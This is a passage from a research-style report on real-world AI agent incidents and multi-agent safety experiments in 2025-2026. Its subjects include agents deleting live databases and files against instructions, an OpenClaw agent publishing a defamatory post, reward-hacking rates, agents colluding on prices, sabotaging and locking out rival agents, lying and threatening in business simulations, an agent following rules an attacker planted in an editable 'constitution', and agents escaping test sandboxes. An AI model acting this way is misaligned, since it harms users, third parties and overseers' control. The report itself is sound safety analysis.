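| November | A professor's lecture notes; update the page numbers | A year of notes and a current syllabus | Everything, through Dropbox | The professor |

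The February case involved Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that she first tried the agent on a test account, where it worked properly. Her test was sensible, but it did not predict what would happen in her main inbox. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) describes the July case, in which Claude Opus 5 confused the two databases, as a lesson in the dangers of unlimited permissions.

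TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains the September deletion. Claude Code was clearing out a test copy that contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location. It followed them to the developer's live files and deleted those as well. An ordinary clean-up script can make this mistake too. The developer had told the agent to leave the live files alone, but it still had permission to delete them.

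The October case is the most doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that an agent wiped a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave an agent access it should not have had. Editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage because the backup system had also failed.

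In November, William Baude of the University of Chicago returned from lunch and found a note in which Claude said it had accidentally deleted his files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* compares his case with earlier ones. Claude admitted the mistake promptly, which made recovery easier. In the earlier Replit case, the agent made a false statement that could have prevented recovery.

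An agent with too much access can also expose data without destroying anything. In March 2026, an agent at Meta made sensitive company and user data available for two hours to employees who were not authorised to see it. Claw Times attributes the story to The Information and says The Guardian confirmed it.

In several of these cases, an agent that was supposed to work on a test system or a copy could also change live data. Whether the loss was permanent depended mostly on whether there was another copy that the deletion could not affect. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, also emphasizes tools. His company, Prisma, makes database software, and its new version no longer has the command that resets a database. He is promoting a product, but removing the command does protect users from mistakes by both people and agents.

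### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold for personal agents. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw's three parts: text files that tell the model how to behave, a connector to services such as email and Slack, and a timer that lets the agent act without being sent a message. Earlier agent frameworks mostly required programming skills, but the United Nations University notes that people could use OpenClaw by messaging it on WhatsApp.

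An AI agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and, as quoted by 404 Media, accused him of "gatekeeping".

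The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and told it to find software projects, write code and submit it on a schedule. He said he neither asked for the attack nor read it before publication. He also said that when the agent told him about negative feedback, he replied only that it should act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the post appeared.

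Shambaugh used the agent's public activity on GitHub to check how independently it worked. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running by itself. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have sent one message at any time or written the instruction in advance. Shambaugh later said he believed the operator's denial, which is plausible but comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to make it.

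The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to "stand down" and to champion free speech, but none to attack anyone. Shambaugh thinks an agent with those instructions could easily have treated the rejection as something to fight. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file themselves, and the operator said he didn't know which model had added or changed some of the lines.

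Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person or the agent had the idea. In the first case, someone has a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment, and in the second, an agent attacked a person who stood in its way. That seems right from the victim's point of view, but the difference matters for prevention. A rule that the operator must approve every post would stop an attack the operator hadn't planned, but not one the operator wanted. Narrower permissions would have helped less here than in the deletion cases, because an agent that is supposed to keep a blog must be able to publish.

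The damage is hard to measure. Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply. He estimates, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had read only its version. Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotations to him, and later withdrew it. The agent's operator apologised, but some people who read the agent's version or the article will not see the apology or the withdrawal.

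### Moltbook and ClawHavoc

Moltbook became well known in early 2026 because its posts seemed to show agents socialising and organising without people. OpenClaw's timer lets an agent read and post without anyone choosing when it posts or what it says, but a person still has to connect the agent to the site and can tell it what to write. 404 Media found "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on Moltbook that people passed off as impressive AI behaviour.

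A security flaw made it even harder to tell who had written what. AI CERTs reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses openly accessible, and that an attacker could have impersonated any agent and read private conversations. A post from an agent's account is therefore weak evidence that the agent wrote it, and even weaker evidence that it did so unprompted. To establish both, an investigator would need the agent's own logs and its operator's messages. The exposure was an ordinary website failure that did not depend on agents interacting, and 1.5 million is the number of tokens exposed, not the number known to have been stolen.

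The matplotlib case contains one possible example of harmful influence between agents. MJ Rathbun's operator connected it to Moltbook early on and assumes that some changes to its personality file came from there. If he is right, posts by other agents, or by people pretending to be agents, may have contributed to the attack on Shambaugh. But this is the operator's guess, and it moves some of the blame away from him.

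OpenClaw users can extend their agents with add-ons called skills, many of which they download from a public site called ClawHub. In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked there, or about 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The criminals behind it disguised the skills as useful tools and included instructions for users to install additional software, which stole passwords and other data.

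People who had given an agent access to their email and files were attractive targets. The malware spread through a shared download site and did not need agents to communicate with one another. Koi counted malicious add-ons, so its figures do not measure how many people installed one or what they lost.

### How often agents cause damage

Three companies that sell security products have counted agent incidents, and their totals differ widely. Manifold lists 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved. PointGuard lists nearly 80 AI security incidents across 2025 and 2026, according to CIO Influence, but includes vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated without anyone suffering harm. Adding the totals would count some events more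 than once.

PointGuard found that more than half of the incidents it listed occurred in the first 90 days of 2026. If the list covers all of 2025, the daily rate in those 90 days was at least four times the previous year's. OpenClaw and Moltbook appeared in those months and attracted much attention from security researchers, so wider use and closer scrutiny probably both contributed to the increase.

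Public lists also lag behind events. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median case in Manifold's list became public 70 days after the first harmful action. At that pace, about half of the incidents that began on 21 August would still have been undisclosed when Manifold made its count on 30 October, so an apparent fall in the latest months would be weak evidence of a real one. The true delay is probably longer, because the median excludes incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. Only 24% of the cases included a full root cause, and only 12% included the exact model and version, which makes it hard to tell which agents are riskier.

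Databases built from news stories can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the date as Friday 25 April, although the 25th was a Saturday. The title of the Replit entry in the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* listing also refers to a "loss of production data", but Lemkin got the data back. These databases are useful for finding cases, but counting permanent losses requires checking each case against the accounts of the people involved.

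Surveys can capture incidents that companies never publish. In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the company Token Security published a survey in which 65% of organisations reported at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. Claw Times reports that the consequences included data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). If these percentages refer only to organisations that had an incident, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed (0.65 × 0.61).

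The survey suggests that such incidents are common enough that many companies recognise them. It cannot show how risky an agent is, because a company with one minor incident counts the same as a company with 50 serious ones, and a company's answer depends heavily on how much it uses agents. The table shows the failure rate per task that would give a company a 65% chance of at least one incident in a year, if every task carried the same independent risk.

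| Agent tasks per year | Failure rate that gives a 65% chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 950 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 95,000 |

The survey could overcount or undercount incidents. Companies may blame an agent for an employee's mistake, as TV4's investigation implies others did, or fail to notice what an agent has done. In the survey, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident in their visibility, but they could not have reported incidents they missed. Token Security also benefits if companies worry about agents.

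A company could measure its own rate much more directly by logging every agent task, each unsanctioned action and whether anyone had to repair the result. Cloud providers could also count the deletions that customers later ask them to reverse, and compare those requested by agents with those requested by people. PocketOS would count as a serious incident in such a record, as would the loss on 13 April, which nobody has linked to an agent.

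## Why limits on single agents can fail for groups

A company that logged every task could work out how often one of its agents does damage, but it couldn't multiply that rate by a hundred to predict what a hundred agents would do together, because agents in a group can divide a job, pass on information, copy one another or get in one another's way. Developers rarely test how agents behave in groups. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation knew of only two kinds of group test in the safety documents that developers publish with new models: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

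### How often single agents cheat

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it gives a baseline for agents working alone. It measures reward hacking on ordinary tasks as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

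The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this table come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that each agent acts independently.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that at least one of 10 agents cheats | Chance that at least one of 100 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
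| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78% on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat.

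The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. If 100 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra always made the same choice, the chance that any of them cheated on a task would stay at 0.8%, but if one cheated, all 100 would. The average number of cheating agents would be the same as if they had acted independently, so we can't tell from a single-agent rate whether failures will be frequent and small or rare and very large.

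### Jobs divided into harmless-looking parts

The GTG-1002 attackers split their work into parts so that Claude could not easily detect its purpose. A safeguard that checks one request at a time may flag none of the parts.

Something similar can happen when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. One project was to work out how a regional bank could grow and raise its profit margins. The lender Countrywide Financial had tackled that problem with discriminatory loans, which led to a $355 million settlement. The other two were programming tasks in which the most profitable solution was also the most harmful.

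Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers measured ethics mainly by how well the results followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On the consulting projects, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. An AI model did the scoring, but human raters who checked 74 of the proposals also rated the single agents' work higher. Their margin was smaller (0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 to 0.42 from the model).

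The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider who might get hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. A single agent's refusal ends the job, but a team can carry on without the member that refused. Reviewers also did little to stop harmful plans. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although its own program was more balanced.

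This explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues did not isolate it. They tried 90 team structures and found that the structure made little difference. The gap also varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from about 2.9 points to 0.3 on the consulting projects and nearly disappeared on a hospital treatment task, but it did not shrink on a news recommendation task. The researchers found no general gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Better training of individual models can therefore make teams behave better, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it had.

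### Shared storage as a channel

Agents can communicate anywhere one can write and another can read. OpenAI's agents used a server meant for software packages, and the agents in AISI's tests used a public code-sharing website.

Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Competing sellers with the same costs may also end up charging the same price, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. But an operator who wanted to prevent price matching couldn't just remove the list, because customers need to see prices.

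In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own computers, email accounts and a shared chat service, then had 20 researchers try to make them fail over two weeks. One researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could edit the document at any time, later added rules, and the agent followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked, which extended the researcher's influence to an agent the researcher had not approached.

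The study shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and report selected cases. They also describe attempts that failed. In one, an agent refused to post a disguised message telling other agents to send out their identifiers and spread false information.

Cutting off communication between agents can cause damage too. In one Anthropic experiment, agents with no way to coordinate shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules. A forum that people can read seems safer than a hidden channel or no channel at all, although agents may still communicate elsewhere.

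### Copying and deference

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether one agent can persuade others to adopt an idea and pass it on. In their first set-up, six agents shared a programming project, and one had instructions to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the view that AI should dominate humans. The researchers had a model rewrite these instructions repeatedly until the belief spread well. They counted an agent as converted only if its final memory file clearly advocated the belief.

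Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the converted Gemini agents abandoned their work and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Few did anything that could have caused serious harm.

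In the second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so an idea could survive only in their files. Here the researchers also spread instructions to act, from saving an advert to deleting a user's files. An agent passed the instructions on in 55% of meetings if it had stored them in the file that its scaffold loads at every start. If it had stored them elsewhere, the rate was 17%, mainly because the agent never brought them up. At the 55% rate, an idea will keep spreading if each agent that holds it meets two others, because it then passes to an average of 1.1 new agents. At the 17% rate, each agent would have to meet at least six others.

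When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, the agents became almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had tried to tailor to them. Some talked the other agent out of the idea. Having a task also helped, because agents focused on it and didn't pass the idea on. Ordinary posts failed to spread the ideas on a copy of Moltbook, and the researchers found no very successful case of such spread on the real site.

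These results are reassuring about strange ideas that distract agents from their work, but less so about the attack on Hugging Face. In that case, the idea came from hundreds of other agents and offered a way to pass the test the agents were stuck on. A warning might not make an agent suspicious of a useful tip. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), which studies models playing social dilemma games against one another, also warns that small changes in behaviour could add up across thousands of agents.

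It is hard to say how much the agents in the Hugging Face attack copied one another. Some cited their peers' example, but nearly all ran on the same model and many faced the same problem, so they might have made the same choice independently. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show some agents the board and others the same technical information with no sign of what other agents were doing.

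Anthropic has better evidence that agents give too much weight to agreement. It gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups did worse even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

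Making agents more sceptical of one another would not solve this, because the groups failed partly by discounting an agent that had important information. Agents can also correct one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When the agent that refused read about this in a shared channel, it warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful.

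Researchers have tested less directly whether agents defer to another agent that gives them orders. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents was an important reason they defer to other agents. That is a problem for developers, since a subagent that questioned every assignment would be of little use. An experiment could give agents an order that conflicts with their operator's rules and vary only whether the order comes from a supervisor, an equal or a stranger.

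### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the agents knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

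Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down competing work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

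That is a large improvement, but in runs that ended in a truce, the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace. In a real company, an outage might already have happened by then.

In some truces, the agents also settled a question that people should have decided. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that seemed fair but would probably favour Rust. After Rust won, the other two agents abandoned what their users had asked for. In other runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide, which seems a much better outcome.

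The agents came into conflict because their instructions left each unable to finish without undoing the others' work. Administrator access made the conflict worse by letting them lock one another out. Researchers could next remove that access, or tell the agents about one another at the start, and see how much of the sabotage remains.

Training agents to defend themselves against other agents carries its own risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic had trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

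### What a group can do that its members can't

Anthropic also compared a coordinated swarm with agents working independently. The swarm had 45 agents looking for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. All the agents in the table ran on Mythos Preview, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

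| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Tokens used | Found per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated swarm | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The comparison that makes the swarm look three times as efficient is unfair, because the independent agents had to search the core code while the swarm could search anywhere. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core code. Counting only those inside it, the swarm's rate falls to about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic calls comparable to the independent agents' rate. Because the independent agents made only 21 finds, their true rate could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens, so the data are consistent with equal efficiency but lean towards the swarm.

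The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, and each found some that the other missed, so network defenders would benefit from using both. An attacker may gain more from coordination than this experiment suggests, because several agents can act before defenders respond, and one agent's discovery can help another take the next step. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes this argument, and it fits the Hugging Face attack, but the experiment did not test it.

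Groups of agents are still bad at some kinds of shared work. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours, the games were poor whichever model it used. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by rarely working on the same files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Poor coordination has probably limited what groups can do so far, but developers have commercial reasons to improve it.

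### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal will try harder to spread it. When operators shut swarms down, the ones that survive will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden.

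The first step of the argument has some support, because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck. But they were stuck on badly designed tests, and their goal was to pass them. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents with the biggest goals will get stuck most often. That may be true of hard tasks, but better models still won't be able to do impossible ones, so agents with modest goals will keep getting stuck too.

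*Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that the reports on the attack show agents passing on goals and methods through messages that later agents read and acted on. This makes it more plausible that goals can evolve within a swarm. It doesn't show that more ambitious goals win, and Anderson acknowledges that this swarm stayed focused on its test.

The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that goals often weaken as they spread. Agents passed ideas on in their own words and mixed them with their standard instructions to be helpful. After several meetings, one message about AI supremacy had become a plan to wait until humans said what they wanted. Another, about American dominance, had become a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. The messages spread just as well after losing their original point, so their survival depended on whether agents would repeat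 them. However, the researchers also produced versions that stayed mostly intact over ten meetings, so this weakening doesn't guarantee safety.

Agents left to themselves have not attempted much either. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents told to keep answering each other continued for at least nine days and started a new project of their own, a set of rules for coordinating. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly 0.2% of what Anthropic's swarm used to look for vulnerabilities. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents acted without detailed instructions, though technical faults may have been partly responsible.

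As for survival, OpenAI's agents built a new message board after the company wiped the first one. But these were mostly new agents with the same impossible tasks and server, so the unchanged conditions explain the second board at least as well as selection does. Anderson also suggests that future models could learn to form swarms by training on data about such incidents, but does not expect this incident to have a large effect.

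The argument may be true of future agents, but little evidence supports it today. A swarm can also do serious damage without an ambitious goal, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which limits were missing

The table compares the limits in eight incidents, including three everyday cases that each involved a single agent. It is a small selection, and because it includes only cases in which something went wrong, it can't show how often each limit prevents harm. In 25 of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, so an operator can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

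| Incident | Network access | Credentials | Classifiers | Live monitoring | Solvable task | Human review | What stopped or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Sandbox failed | Some exposed online | Off | Alert two weeks earlier | Often not | Staff let tests continue | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Sandbox failed | Agents read 956 secrets | Off | Raised an alert | Often not | Staff stopped the tests | The alert and shutdown |
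| Claude's break-ins during tests | Open by mistake | One victim's leaked | Off | Caught nothing | Not always | None during the runs | One model stopped itself |
| AISI's tests | Open on purpose | Some left in public | Off | Not designed for this | Not always | A maintainer rejected the code | Wary outsiders, then AISI staff |
| GTG-1002 | Attackers' choice | Stolen | Did not prevent it | Anthropic detected it | Not relevant | Attackers approved key steps | Anthropic's detection |
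| PocketOS deletion | Needed for the work | One token opened everything | Not relevant | None reported | Login problem | No confirmation needed | Host recovered the data |
| Replit deletion | Needed for the work | Reached live data | Not relevant | None reported | Unknown | Nothing enforced the freeze | User recovered the data |
| Attack on matplotlib maintainer | Needed for the work | Agent's own accounts | Not relevant | None reported | Code rejected | None before publication | Nothing before publication |

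Classifiers were off in all four incidents that happened during tests, so only network limits and credentials were left to contain the agents. These limits have an advantage with groups, because a token that can't delete data can't do so however many agents hold it, while a classifier has to catch each agent separately. But one flaw in a shared limit can let every agent through, as the exposed Hugging Face credentials did.
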